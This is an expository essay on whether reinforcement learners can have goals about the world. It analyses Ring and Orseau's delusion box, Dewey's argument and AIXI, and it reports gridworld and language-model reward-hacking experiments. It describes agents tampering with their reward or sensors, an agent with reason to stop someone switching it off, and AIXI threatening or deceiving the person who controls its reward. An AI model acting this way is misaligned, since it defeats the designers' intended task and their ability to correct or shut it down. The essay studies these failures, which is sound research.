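# Can reinforcement learners have goals about states of the world?

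## What does a reinforcement learner maximise, and what would a goal about the world be?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts and receives a number, called the reward, that indicates how well things are going. Over many attempts, the system shifts towards behaviour that leads to more reward. Researchers have taught robots to walk this way by giving reward in proportion to forward motion. The designers want an outcome in the world, such as a robot that walks, and they try to choose the rewards so that a system that collects a lot of reward will also have achieved that outcome.

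In 2011 Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, and separately Daniel Dewey, argued that an agent built to maximise a reward signal has a goal about the signal, not about the job it is given. On their view, the rest of the world matters to the agent only so far as it affects the signal. Whether they were right depends on what such an agent maximises and what it would take for it to maximise something else.

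### The agent and its environment

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, describes reinforcement learning as an interaction between an agent and its environment. The agent is whatever makes the decisions, and the environment is everything outside it. At each time step, the agent picks an action and the environment responds with a new situation and a reward.

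One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. It receives +1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. With a low battery it can search for cans, wait for somebody to bring one, or go home to recharge. Searching finds more cans than waiting does, but it drains the battery, so the choice that pays best now may cost more later. For that reason the agent's objective is a total over time. At step k, with m as the last step, it chooses its actions so as to maximise

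E[rₖ + rₖ₊₁ + … + rₘ]

Here rₖ is the reward at step k, and E is the expected value, the average over possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Many versions give later rewards less weight, which doesn't affect what follows. An agent whose choices maximise this sum is a reward-signal maximiser. The term describes an ideal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) quotes a reminder from the same textbook that a learning agent is always trying to increase its reward but may never reach the maximum.

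The formula has no term for cans. Cans affect its value only because the designers tied the reward to them, trusting that their goal could be expressed as maximising reward. The reward hypothesis is the claim that every goal can be expressed this way.

The textbook counts anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. This includes a robot's motors and sensors, and also the computation of its reward, even if that computation runs on a chip inside the robot's casing. The chapter adds that the reward computation has to lie outside the agent because it defines the task. But an agent can still affect things outside it, as a robot does when it moves cans. If a robot has arms and its reward is computed in a box on the wall, its actions can affect that box too.

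In the simplest formal model, the Markov decision process, the agent sees the state, which is everything about the present that affects what happens next. Abel and colleagues contrast this with the partially observable version, in which the agent receives only an observation, such as a camera image. The environment state is how things are outside the agent, including the can behind the closed door.

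Abel and Ho write in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) that an agent that receives only a stream of observations can want only to steer that stream. This is close to the 2011 conclusion. They state their claim as a consequence of the set-up, on the way to a theorem about which preferences rewards can express, and do not argue for it at length. An opponent could reply that an agent may learn about the world only through observations and still rank futures by something other than those observations.

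### AIXI and the interaction history

Ring and Orseau modelled their agents on AIXI, an ideal reinforcement learner devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In Hutter's informal description in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), AIXI takes an action in each cycle and then receives an observation (such as a camera image) and a reward. It has access only to its interaction history, the full sequence of actions and inputs so far, and not to the state of the environment. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) defines a policy, the rule by which an agent acts, as a function from histories to actions.

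AIXI treats its environment as an unknown computer program. It starts with every program that could be producing its inputs and rules out those whose output conflicts with the history. It gives each remaining program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler explanations count for more. For each course of action, AIXI then calculates the weighted average of total future reward across these programs, and it takes the first step of the course with the highest average.

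No computer can run this procedure exactly, although Hutter reports an approximation that learned Pac-Man and a small version of poker without knowing the rules. AIXI is useful in this debate because, as Ring and Orseau point out, only an uncomputable agent is guaranteed to find the optimal strategy. If such an agent does something its designers would hate, the fault can't be in its planning and is probably in its objective.

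Ring and Orseau also treat the reward as one part of the observation. They describe each agent by a utility function, which scores any history with a number between 0 and 1. For their reinforcement learner, the utility of a history is the latest reward in it, while for another of their agents it is 1 at the moment when the observations satisfy some goal and 0 otherwise. The same methods of prediction and planning can therefore serve quite different objectives. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, have since worked out a rigorous version of AIXI for utilities of whole histories. They note that the original AIXI covers only agents that maximise an external reward signal.

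### A robot that fetches diamonds

Suppose some designers want a robot to bring diamonds into a room. A camera hangs from the ceiling. Once a minute, a program counts the diamonds in the camera's image and sends the count to the robot as its reward. The robot also receives the image.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues use a similar example in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). An agent on a grid pushes diamonds and rocks around and earns a reward equal to the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. They distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. For the diamond robot, the intended reward is the number of diamonds in the room and the observed reward is whatever number the counting program sends.

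A utility function for this robot could take as its input the reward, the observations, the whole history, or the diamonds. On a normal day all four give the same score. The table shows their scores at a single step in each of four situations, all with exactly two real diamonds in the room.

| The utility function counts | Nothing is amiss | The robot has rewritten the counting program to send 10 | The robot has hung a photograph of ten diamonds in front of the lens | A stranger hung that photograph before the robot's first step |
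|---|---|---|---|---|
| the reward received | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| diamonds in the latest image | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| diamonds in the latest image, but 0 if the history shows the robot covering the lens | 2 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| diamonds in the room | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Scoring the image instead of the reward removes the robot's incentive to rewrite the counting program, but not its incentive to hang the photograph. A function of the whole history can penalise the robot for hanging it, since the history includes the robot's own actions. This doesn't help when a stranger hangs the photograph. Suppose one room holds two diamonds and the stranger's photograph, another really held ten diamonds from the start, and the photograph is good enough that the robot's inputs never differ between the two. The two histories are then identical, so any function of the history must give them the same score. A function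 of the environment state can give 2 to the first room and 10 to the second.

A goal of that last sort is a world-directed goal, one whose satisfaction depends on the environment state and not on what the agent is told about it. A robot with such a goal is just as easy to fool, because it still has to estimate the number of diamonds from its history, and the stranger's photograph would mislead it. But if the robot considers hanging the photograph itself, it can predict that the count will go to ten while the number of diamonds stays at two. A reward-signal maximiser would rank that plan by the count of ten, whereas a robot with the world-directed goal would rank it by the two actual diamonds.

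### Ends, means and wireheading

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal only as a means to something else. Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. For a reward-signal maximiser, fetching diamonds and rewriting the counting program both meet that definition. The robot fetches diamonds only as long as fetching is its best route to a high total.

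Designers themselves sometimes confuse means with ends by rewarding a step towards the goal instead of the goal. The textbook chapter warns against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, since it might learn to capture pieces and lose. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) recounts a case from 1998 in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving closer to its destination. The cyclist learned to circle the destination, collecting reward indefinitely without ever arriving. Nobody had tampered with the reward, so the fault was in how the designers had specified it.

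Wireheading is a different failure, in which an agent gains reward by interfering with how the reward is produced or sensed instead of by doing the task. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) gives the classic illustration: rats would work only for an electric current to certain parts of the brain. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) reprints Olds's own account of one test, in which a rat that had gone 24 hours without food was given the current halfway along a passage that led to food. The rat stopped there and never went on to eat.

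Hutter thought AIXI was unlikely to do the same, because an agent that neglects itself dies early and forfeits the reward of a long life, though he referred readers to Ring and Orseau on the point. His reason holds for the starving rat but is weaker for a robot that rewrites one line of a counting program and keeps charging its battery.

### Three senses of having a goal

Saying that a robot has the goal of filling the room with diamonds can mean three things. It can mean that the robot's formal objective ranks possible futures by the number of diamonds in the room. It can mean that a designer can specify the goal in a form that a real machine can run and that targets diamonds rather than images of them. Or it can mean that the trained system keeps pursuing diamonds as circumstances change, whatever formula its trainers used.

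It is easy to write down the objective "maximise the number of diamonds in the room", which ranks futures by diamonds, but an engineer who has to turn it into code will find that every quantity the code can read arrives through some sensor. The formal objective used in training also does not determine what the trained network will pursue. Suppose that engineers train a neural network using a camera's count of diamonds as the reward, and that in every training run the diamonds happen to lie under a blue lamp. The formal objective ranks futures by reward, but the trained network might pursue high counts, diamonds or blue lamps.

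Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, draw a similar three-way distinction for machine learning in general. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, the design specification is the proxy the designer builds in, and the revealed specification is what the system does when it runs. The design specification is the same as the formal objective, but the other two fit less well. The question about designers is whether they can turn what they want into a design, and the ideal specification covers only what they want. The revealed specification describes behaviour, which can fit more than one goal. For example, a robot that carries diamonds into the room all day may have either the diamonds or the count as its goal.

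*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes target states, the states of the world that an agent's actions aim at, from success metrics, the quantities by which the agent represents how valuable a state is. This distinction helps explain why people talk past each other on this question. Someone could accept that reward is the robot's success metric and still hold that diamonds in the room are its target state.

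AIXI and its relatives always pursue their formal objective, because they are defined as taking whichever action their equation scores highest. Ring and Orseau can therefore predict an agent's behaviour directly from its utility function, as they do when they give their agents a delusion box, a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. Their argument is about how a formal objective ranks actions. Dewey's also covers what a designer can specify with rewards. Neither argument addresses a neural network that was trained on reward and whose aims, if it has any, formed during training.

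## What does the delusion box of Ring and Orseau show?

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that predict and plan in the same way and differ only in what they score and which future steps they count. All four can rewrite their own inputs. Three of them do, although only one of those three seeks reward.

### How the agents choose

Write h for the interaction history so far, ha for that history followed by an action a, and hao for the history once an observation o has come back. The agent takes the action with the highest value v(ha). An action is worth the average value of the histories it could lead to, weighted by their probabilities:

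v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

A history is worth its own utility plus the value of the best action that can follow it:

v(h) = w(t, |h|) · u(h) + maxₐ v(ha)

The utility function u scores histories. The horizon function w sets how much weight an agent deciding at step t gives to the utility at step |h|, where |h| is the length of the history h. The function ρ represents the agent's beliefs. Like AIXI, the agent gives a prior weight to every program that could be the environment, and ρ(h) is the total prior weight of the programs that fit h.

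The environment state has no place of its own in these equations. Environments come in only through ρ, as possible sources of observations.

| Agent | Utility of a history | Future steps that count |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | the latest reward, between 0 and 1 | the next m steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations meet the goal, which can happen only once, and otherwise 0 | all of them, but each step of delay halves the value |
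| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the latest observation correctly, otherwise 0 | the next m steps, equally |
| Knowledge-seeking | −ρ(h), so the score rises as the history rules out more programs | only the step m steps ahead |

### The box

Ring and Orseau then split the environment into two parts. The inner environment is the world the designers care about. The delusion box sits between that world and the agent, and every observation passes through it. The box applies a function d that turns one observation into another, and the agent supplies the code for d. An action is therefore a pair:

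action = ⟨program for the box, ordinary action⟩

The inner environment reacts only to the ordinary action and can't read the program. At the start the box passes everything through unchanged.

For the diamond robot, the box could be a small computer on the cable that carries the camera image and the diamond count. At each step, the robot sends code to that computer and a movement command to its wheels. The robot doesn't know at first that its actions have these two parts and has to find out by trying things. Ring and Orseau mean the box to stand for any such shortcut, such as reprogramming the hardware that produces the reward.

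In Everitt and colleagues' version, the box surrounds both the agent and the program that computes the reward, so the agent controls that program's input. They group it with an imagined self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver and stops driving because it already appears to have arrived. For the diamond robot, the equivalent is hanging the photograph in front of the lens. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner can get reward more easily, because the reward itself passes through the box and the agent can overwrite the number. Locking the counting program in a safe would not prevent either kind of tampering.

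### When a reward-signal maximiser uses the box

The reinforcement-learning agent needs only a short program that leaves the image unchanged and replaces the reward with 1, the maximum. Whether it sends this program depends on how sure it is that the box exists.

Let P be the probability that the agent gives to there being one, and let r be the average reward per step that it expects if there is a box and it leaves the box alone. Measure the value of a plan as average reward per step. If the agent sends the program and the box exists, it receives 1 at every step. If the box doesn't exist, it receives at least 0. Using the box is therefore worth at least

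P · 1 + (1 − P) · 0 = P

If the agent abstains and the box exists, it receives r on average. If the box doesn't exist, it can receive at most 1. Abstaining is therefore worth at most

P · r + (1 − P) · 1 = 1 − P(1 − r)

Once the least that using the box can be worth exceeds the most that abstaining can be worth, the agent uses the box. That happens when P > 1 − P(1 − r), which rearranges to

P > 1 / (2 − r)

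Suppose that fetching diamonds brings the robot 0.6 per step. The threshold is then 1/1.4, or about 0.714. At P = 0.8, using the box is worth at least 0.80 and abstaining at most 0.68, so the robot uses it. At P = 0.5, using the box is worth at least 0.50 and abstaining at most 0.80, so we can't tell from these bounds which the robot will choose. It might still use the box, because both bounds are pessimistic about doing so. They assume that if there is no box, trying to use it earns nothing and abstaining earns the maximum.

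The more reward an agent earns honestly, the surer it must be before the argument applies to it. At r = 0.9, the threshold for P is about 0.91. But as long as honest work earns less than the maximum, some P below 1 is high enough.

The argument therefore depends mostly on P, and Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to make P high enough. Bill Hibbard, who later proposed a remedy, restates this step in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), saying that the agent can bring P arbitrarily close to 1 by exploring. But the agent may not explore that much. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, cites a 2010 result of Orseau's that AIXI doesn't explore enough to be sure of behaving optimally in the long run. An agent that never tried the box, and never came across other evidence of one, could go on fetching diamonds indefinitely. Designers could hardly rely on a very capable agent staying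 ignorant of its own wiring, though.

Ring and Orseau openly offer "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs, and Hibbard also remarks that the arguments are formal in style but incomplete as proofs. The gap in the argument is small for the reinforcement learner, because the inequality holds and the only step left is to show that a given agent will come to believe in the box.

Once the box is sending a constant 1, no ordinary action can raise the reward. The robot may keep moving and even carry in a diamond, but it no longer has a reason to prefer that to anything else. (Ring and Orseau's agents break ties by taking whichever action comes first in a fixed order.) The program changes only the reward, so the robot still receives the camera image and could still count the diamonds correctly. Ring and Orseau compare using the box with human drug use, but point out that their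 agent keeps its ability to reason and take in information.

### Agents with no reward to seize

The goal-seeking agent has no reward signal, and it uses the box too. Its utility depends on its observations alone. Say the robot's goal is to receive an image with ten diamonds in it. The box can supply that image in one step, while fetching the diamonds takes at least eight. Each step of delay halves the value, so the box is worth at least P · 2⁻¹ and honest work at most 2⁻⁸. The robot uses the box once P exceeds 2⁻⁷, which is less than one per cent. In general, if n is the length of the shortest run of observations that meets the goal and l is the number of steps that honest work takes, the threshold is

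P > 2ⁿ⁻ˡ

The figure is low because the agent discounts delayed rewards. If working without the box were certain to succeed and delay did not reduce a reward's value, the box would offer no advantage and the argument would fail. But real work is seldom certain to succeed, and an image that the agent writes for itself is as sure to succeed as the box.

This case matters most for the question of what reinforcement learners can want, because it shows that the problem can arise without a reward channel. It arises because the agent scores its inputs and also controls them. If an engineer removed the reward channel and wrote the goal in terms of diamonds in the image, that would not make the robot care about diamonds. The robot would still send a program to the box, but a different one.

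Ring and Orseau's framework allows other utility functions. A designer could give a score of 0 to any history in which the agent had sent the box a new program. That works if the designer knows beforehand which part of an action operates the box. But a robot might tape over its lens or build a screen in front of it, and the designer would have to list all such tricks in advance.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) observed that the box is an exact match for the electrode experiments on rats when the agent has a reward signal, and that it naturally extends the idea of wireheading to agents without one. His proposed solution was to compute utility from a model of the world that the agent infers from its history.

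The prediction-seeking agent has no reward signal either. It scores a point for each observation it predicts correctly. Such a learner makes roughly −log₂ ρ(q) mistakes before it identifies the environment q, because each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining candidates. If the environment's program is 1,000 bits long, the agent makes about 1,000 mistakes. It makes fewer mistakes in learning that there is some sort of box than in learning everything behind it. Once it concludes that there is a box, it can program a stream of identical observations and never be wrong again. Unlike the reinforcement learner, it has to replace everything it receives, so it blinds itself, as does the goal-seeking agent.

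### Why the knowledge-seeking agent abstains

The knowledge-seeking agent gains utility by ruling out programs that might describe its environment. Suppose it knows there is a box, but eight inner environments are still possible, each with a weight of 1/8. If it programs the box to send images it has chosen, those images will be the same whichever environment is real. They rule out none of the eight, so the total weight stays at 1 and the utility at −1. The agent instead leaves the box alone and observes the world, because two observations that each rule out half of the remaining environments would reduce the total weight to 1/4 and raise the utility to −1/4.

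Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that already knows its true environment but still scores itself by ρ, and they expect the learning version to behave much the same way. They claim only that the agent won't use the box consistently. Using it occasionally may be worthwhile, for instance to find out what it does.

From this they conclude that the other three agents care only about some inner value, whereas the knowledge seeker is interested in the environment. But the knowledge seeker's score is also a function of the history, so its goal isn't world-directed either. An agent that scores inputs will use the box when the inputs it can fabricate score higher than the ones it can expect from the world. With the box, an agent can give itself a reward of 1, an image of ten diamonds or a string of zeros. The knowledge seeker abstains because it can't learn anything new about the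 inner environment from inputs it wrote itself.

A knowledge-seeking agent would have a reason to use the box if the box could produce random observations. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard says that the agent won't use the box, provided that programs in it can't generate every observation at random with equal probability. Random digits are very hard to predict, so each one rules out a large share of the programs that fitted the earlier history. The agent's score therefore rises even though it has learned nothing about the room. Noise can mislead knowledge seekers of this type even without a box. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that it distracts them from telling environments apart. When Aslanides ran two such agents in a small maze with a source of noise, both stayed with the noise and stopped exploring.

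Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, repaired the definition. Their agent maximises the information it expects to gain about which environment it is in, and it doesn't count noise as information. In Aslanides's maze this version explored normally. It would presumably not seek out a box that sends random digits, because it would learn nothing about the inner environment from digits it had asked for.

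Ring and Orseau end by recommending the knowledge-seeking agent as perhaps the best basis for artificial general intelligence. The agent behaves as designed, but it would be of little use to someone who wanted diamonds in a room, because it would move a diamond only when it would learn something by doing so.

### Agents that have met a box

Aslanides also built a demonstration of wireheading. His software runs approximations of AIXI in a web browser, on a grid where the agent normally searches for a tile that dispenses reward. He added another tile that alters the agent's sensors so that every later observation comes with the largest reward the program can represent, about 10¹⁶. The agent plans six steps ahead, so it explores as usual until the altering tile is within six steps, then gives up the search and goes straight there. After that it does nothing useful, because every action brings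 the same reward.

The demonstration illustrates the argument but doesn't test it. The agent heads for the tile before it has ever stood on it, so its model of the grid must already predict what the tile does. In Ring and Orseau's terms, the demonstration starts with a high P. It also shows that an agent with a short horizon can move around near a delusion box for some time without entering it, which an ideal planner's behavior would not show.

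In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Leike, Martic and colleagues including Orseau, the agents had to find the shortcut for themselves. In one environment, an agent waters tomatoes by walking over them, and each watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at each step. The reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. One cell holds a bucket, and an agent standing there has the bucket over its head and sees every tomato as watered. The researchers trained two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to use the bucket instead of watering the plants, and collected high reward while the plants dried out. They explored largely by random moves, so a system doesn't need AIXI's powers of inference to end up in a delusion box if the box is one cell in a small garden.

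Leike and colleagues write that Ring and Orseau showed any reinforcement learning agent to be vulnerable to the box, but they leave out the condition on P. They also raise a fair objection on the agent's behalf, that it can't know the bucket is a cheat and not an ingenious sprinkler, because the two look the same from the reward alone.

The evidence from language models is less clear. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the same garden into text and tested several models in it without training them on the task. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 in reward for tomatoes that looked watered and 3.41 for tomatoes that were watered. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. They take the gap as a sign that GPT-5-mini was exploiting its observations. But their prompts gave the models the grid and the possible moves without an objective, and a model that doesn't know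 what the bucket is for may stand in it by mistake. They found a similar mistake in another environment, where a model scored well for not resisting shutdown because it mistook the shutdown tile for an object to collect.

The 2011 argument also doesn't explain every failure that resembles the delusion box. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) rewarded agents for relieving a set of needs that grew over time. The agents also had a task, to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One extra action reset all the needs at once. Agents solved the task in 71 of 80 training runs without that action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. Yet they could have received more reward by solving the task. Relieving needs could never yield more than 0.75 in an episode, and in all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, some route that solved the task yielded more than that. The best plans he found solved the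 task and used the reset once or twice along the way, at the start and sometimes again just before the goal.

An ideal reward-signal maximiser would have both tampered and done the task. Metoyer's agents failed because the learning algorithm never found that plan, and with a penalty of 0.1 per press they did the task again in every run. Ring and Orseau's agent, by contrast, abandons its task because the box gives the maximum reward at every step over which the agent counts reward, so doing the task can't add any.

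### When the world can overwrite the agent

AIXI treats itself as outside its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explain this with a common comparison to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. The game can affect which buttons he presses, but not how he chooses them. The delusion box argument keeps this assumption. The box changes the agent's observations, but nothing in the environment can change the agent itself. Ring and Orseau note that such agents are immortal and have nothing to lose by using the box.

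A robot could lose a good deal if somebody unplugged or reprogrammed it. In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau therefore put the agent's code inside the inner environment, which can read and overwrite it. Each action now consists of a program for the box, an ordinary action and a proposed new version of the agent's own code. Each observation includes the code that will actually run next. A companion paper deals with agents that modify themselves.

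For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 whenever its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. This agent can stop exploring and so fail to learn. For example, an environment might leave the agent alone when it takes action 1 but delete its code for one step when it takes action 0. Once the agent assigns this a high enough probability, it will never take action 0 again, so it could not find out if action 0 later became harmless or led to something valuable.

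Their main result about mortality is that an optimal reinforcement learner with a delusion box can be equivalent to this survival agent. The argument covers a special case with two conditions:

- The only code that can replace the agent's own is a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and always sets the box to send 0.
- Everything in the inner environment's output, including the true reward, can still reach the agent as information, so using the box doesn't blind it.

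Under these conditions, an optimal agent whose code is intact keeps the box at 1 and receives a reward of 1 at every step. If the simpleton has replaced it, the reward is 0. The reward therefore equals the survival agent's utility, which is 1 exactly when the original code is still in place. The two agents look equally far ahead, so they make the same choices.

The agent's ordinary actions stopped mattering once the reward was fixed at 1, but they matter again now because the agent can use them to protect its code and its box. It still has no reason to fetch diamonds. If somebody comes into the room to switch the box off, the agent has a reason to stop them.

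How far this carries over to real machines depends on what happens after the agent is replaced. Ring and Orseau's agent protects itself because they gave its replacement the lowest reward on the scale. If the simpleton left the box sending 1, the reward would be 1 either way, and the agent would have no reason to protect itself. The range of rewards also matters. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies a relative of AIXI that knows its true environment. The paper defines death as the point at which observations stop, and in its model death counts the same as receiving 0 for ever. The agent avoids certain death if rewards are never negative, but seeks it if the same rewards are shifted down to run from −1 to 0. With a delusion box and rewards from −1 to 0, the best the agent could do by staying alive would be to hold its reward at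 0, which is also the value of death, so it would be indifferent.

Ring and Orseau call their conditions "reasonable circumstances". That is fair for many designs, because a machine that has lost control of its reward channel will usually receive less than the maximum reward. But they prove the equivalence only for the agent that already knows its environment, and they assume that a learner would come to behave the same way.

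Ring and Orseau offer mostly expectations, rather than results, for the other agents. The goal-seeking agent has to replace its observations to use the box, and while it does so it can't watch for danger. It might therefore look for a safe place in the inner environment before using the box. Ring and Orseau suggest it could make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. It might instead pursue its goal without the box, if that carried less risk. The prediction-seeking agent is in a worse position, because it may make a wrong prediction each time it looks at the outside world.

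The knowledge-seeking agent also needs to stay intact, since a simpleton learns nothing, but survival isn't enough for it. Ring and Orseau show this with a simpler agent that scores a point each time an observation surprises it. This agent has to be running to be surprised, but it can run for a long time without being surprised. Its utility function therefore differs from the survival agent's, and it still has to investigate its environment.

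Even in this half of the paper, the agent is only partly inside its world. Its code is there, but an infinitely fast device outside the environment runs it. In the survival result, therefore, the environment can delete the agent's code but can never make the agent run short of time to think. Orseau and Ring later went further and described an agent that is only a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter think this version seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt its value as a theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

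## Why did Dewey say that reinforcement learning cannot express other final goals?

Ring and Orseau worked out what their agents would do with a particular device, whereas Dewey's argument in *Learning What to Value* (2011) relies only on the formula by which a reinforcement learner chooses its actions. He concluded that it has "no language in which to express alternative final goals".

### Equal rewards, different worlds

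Dewey's formula is a slightly simplified version of AIXI's. With h and a as before, let h′ be a complete history that could follow, running to the last step m. The agent takes the action that maximises

Σ P(h′ | ha) · (rₖ + … + rₘ)

The sum covers every possible h′. P(h′ | ha) is the probability that the agent gives to h′ if it takes action a, and rₖ to rₘ are the rewards in h′ from the present step onwards. The argument then goes as follows:

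1. A reward-signal maximiser ranks possible futures only by the rewards in them.
2. Some possible futures contain the same rewards but differ in the state of the world.
3. The agent therefore ranks those futures equally.
4. An agent with a final goal about the world would rank some of them differently.
5. So a reward-signal maximiser has no final goal about the world.

The diamond robot could carry one diamond into the room each minute for three minutes, and the counting program would send it rewards of 1, 2 and 3. It could instead change the program to send the same rewards whatever the camera shows, and leave the room empty. The rewards add up to 6 either way, so the robot is indifferent between a room with three diamonds and a room with none. If it could make the program send 10 each time, it would get 30, and it would prefer that future to the other two.

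The robot could easily tell these futures apart, because in one of them the camera shows an empty room throughout. The images are in its history, and it uses them to predict rewards, but the sum it maximises doesn't include them. Dewey's complaint is that the reward sum leaves out most of what the agent receives. This is narrower than Abel and Ho's claim that an agent which receives only observations can want only to steer them.

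Premise 1 is true by definition, and premise 4 follows from what a goal about the world is. An engineer might hope to make premise 2 false. If reward matched the number of diamonds in every future the robot could bring about, ranking futures by reward would be the same as ranking them by diamonds.

### Agent implementations

Dewey thought engineers could not ensure that a real agent gets reward only by achieving the intended goal, because the agent is a machine in a world that they only partly control. He called the physical device that carries out an agent's policy an "agent implementation", and it carries out the policy only until something in the environment damages or alters it. The author of a chess program can make winning the only source of reward, but nobody can do the same for a robot rewarded for diamonds in a room, because a capable robot could tamper with the camera, the cable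 or the computer that counts the diamonds.

Designers can still try to make fetching diamonds the best way for the robot to earn reward. Suppose that fetching diamonds earns an average reward of 5 a minute, and that a doctored program would send 10. A guard watches the computer, and if he catches the robot tampering, it receives no reward from then on. If tampering succeeds with probability q, its expected reward is 10q a minute, so the robot fetches diamonds as long as q is below 0.5. Better security lowers q, and a cleverer robot raises it. But whatever q is, diamonds matter to the robot only for the reward they bring.

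Heinisch's *Universal agents and utility functions* gives an example with a person in place of the counting program. If AIXI gets its reward whenever a man called Bob presses a button, it could get the reward by doing what Bob wants, or by threatening him, deceiving him or getting somebody else to replace him.

Dewey accepts that reinforcement learners may find human goals useful for getting reward. He thinks this can't last once agents are as intelligent as people, especially if they can keep improving themselves, as the mathematician I. J. Good predicted in 1965. The five steps show that diamonds are only a means to reward for the robot, but they don't establish Dewey's prediction. People reliably do plenty of work for a wage, and a robot whose q stayed small would fetch diamonds for as long as it ran. Someone who trusts the guard and the lock can therefore accept all five steps and still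 disagree with Dewey about how q will change as machines become more capable.

### From rewards to "states of affairs"

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) use the argument to contrast reinforcement learners with the advanced AI that concerns them. They say in a footnote that the only goal of the reinforcement learners of the time is to maximise expected reward, and that such an agent may hijack its own reward function. The advanced AI would instead have a utility function that encodes value for "states of affairs", an idea for which they cite both Dewey and Hibbard. In a second footnote, they criticise Shane Legg's formal definition of intelligence, which scores agents on reinforcement learning problems. They want a measure that also covers goals about states of affairs, and they report that Dewey, and Ring and Orseau, had argued that reinforcement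 learners cannot have such goals.

Dewey allowed that a reinforcement learner might pursue human goals as a means to reward, so "impossible" is too strong a summary of his view. The contrast also leaves out a difference between the two works cited for the alternative. Hibbard computes utility from a model of the world, whereas Dewey's alternative formula scores interaction histories. Under this formula, ten diamonds in a room can affect a history's score only through the evidence of them in that history.

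Even a utility function about states of affairs would not ensure that a machine had the goal its designers intended. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a machine with the goal of maximising human pleasure, where pleasure is defined by what happens in the brain. It might rewire people's brains so that they felt the greatest possible pleasure while lying motionless on the ground.

### The observation-utility maximiser

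Dewey's alternative keeps the prediction and replaces the sum of rewards with a fixed utility function U of the whole history, including the agent's actions. The agent now maximises

Σ P(h′ | ha) · U(h′)

He calls this an observation-utility maximiser. It can rank the robot's two futures differently, since one history contains images of diamonds and the other contains images of an empty room. If U(h′) is the sum of the rewards in h′, the agent is a reinforcement learner again, as Heinisch notes when she makes the same substitution in AIXI. She says that specifying a utility function is strictly harder than specifying rewards, because the designers need the whole function in advance, and strictly safer for the same reasons. It is safer in the sense that the best utility function can do at least as well as the best reward scheme, but a badly written function could still do worse than a decent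 reward scheme.

Dewey makes three claims about the new agent: it will not alter its utility function, falsify its memories or tamper with its sensors.

Suppose the robot could replace U with a function that gives every history a 10. If U sat in a separate box that sent rewards to a reinforcement learner, the learner would predict that the box would send 10s after the change, so it would make the change. The observation-utility maximiser instead scores the predicted future with its current U. In that future the robot has no reason to fetch anything and the room stays empty, so the current U gives that future a low score and the robot does not make the change. Later work has proved versions of this claim and found conditions under which it fails.

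The reasoning about memories is similar. The robot could add ten false deliveries to its records, and it would then rely on them. But when it decides whether to do this, it scores the history it expects to result, including the forgery. In that history, no diamonds arrive, and the deceived robot doesn't look for any.

Sensor tampering is harder to rule out. If U gives the highest score to any image of ten diamonds, judging plans by the present U does not discourage the robot from hanging a photograph in front of its camera. Dewey answers that a properly designed U accounts for the reliability of the sensors. The history contains evidence that the robot tampered with the camera, so U gives little weight to the images that follow. The claims about the utility function and the memories rest on how the agent uses U, but the claim about sensors also depends on what the designers wrote into U.

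### Why the goal-seeking agent tampers

Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent seems to be a counterexample. It has a fixed utility function and no reward signal, but it still uses the delusion box.

The two agents' utility functions take different inputs. Ring and Orseau define the goal-seeker's utility as g(o₁, …, oₙ), a function of the observations only. The program for the box is part of the action, so g doesn't depend on it, and an image the agent made itself scores the same as an identical image from the room. Dewey's U also depends on the actions. Hibbard calls this difference critical for his own proposal, in which utility has to depend on both actions and observations because the agent infers its model of the world from both.

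Some numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose the room holds either ten diamonds or none, and the camera shows either ten or none. If the robot spends the day fetching, there is a 0.5 probability that ten diamonds will be in the room by evening, and the camera is right 95% of the time. An evening image of ten diamonds then means that they are there with probability

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95

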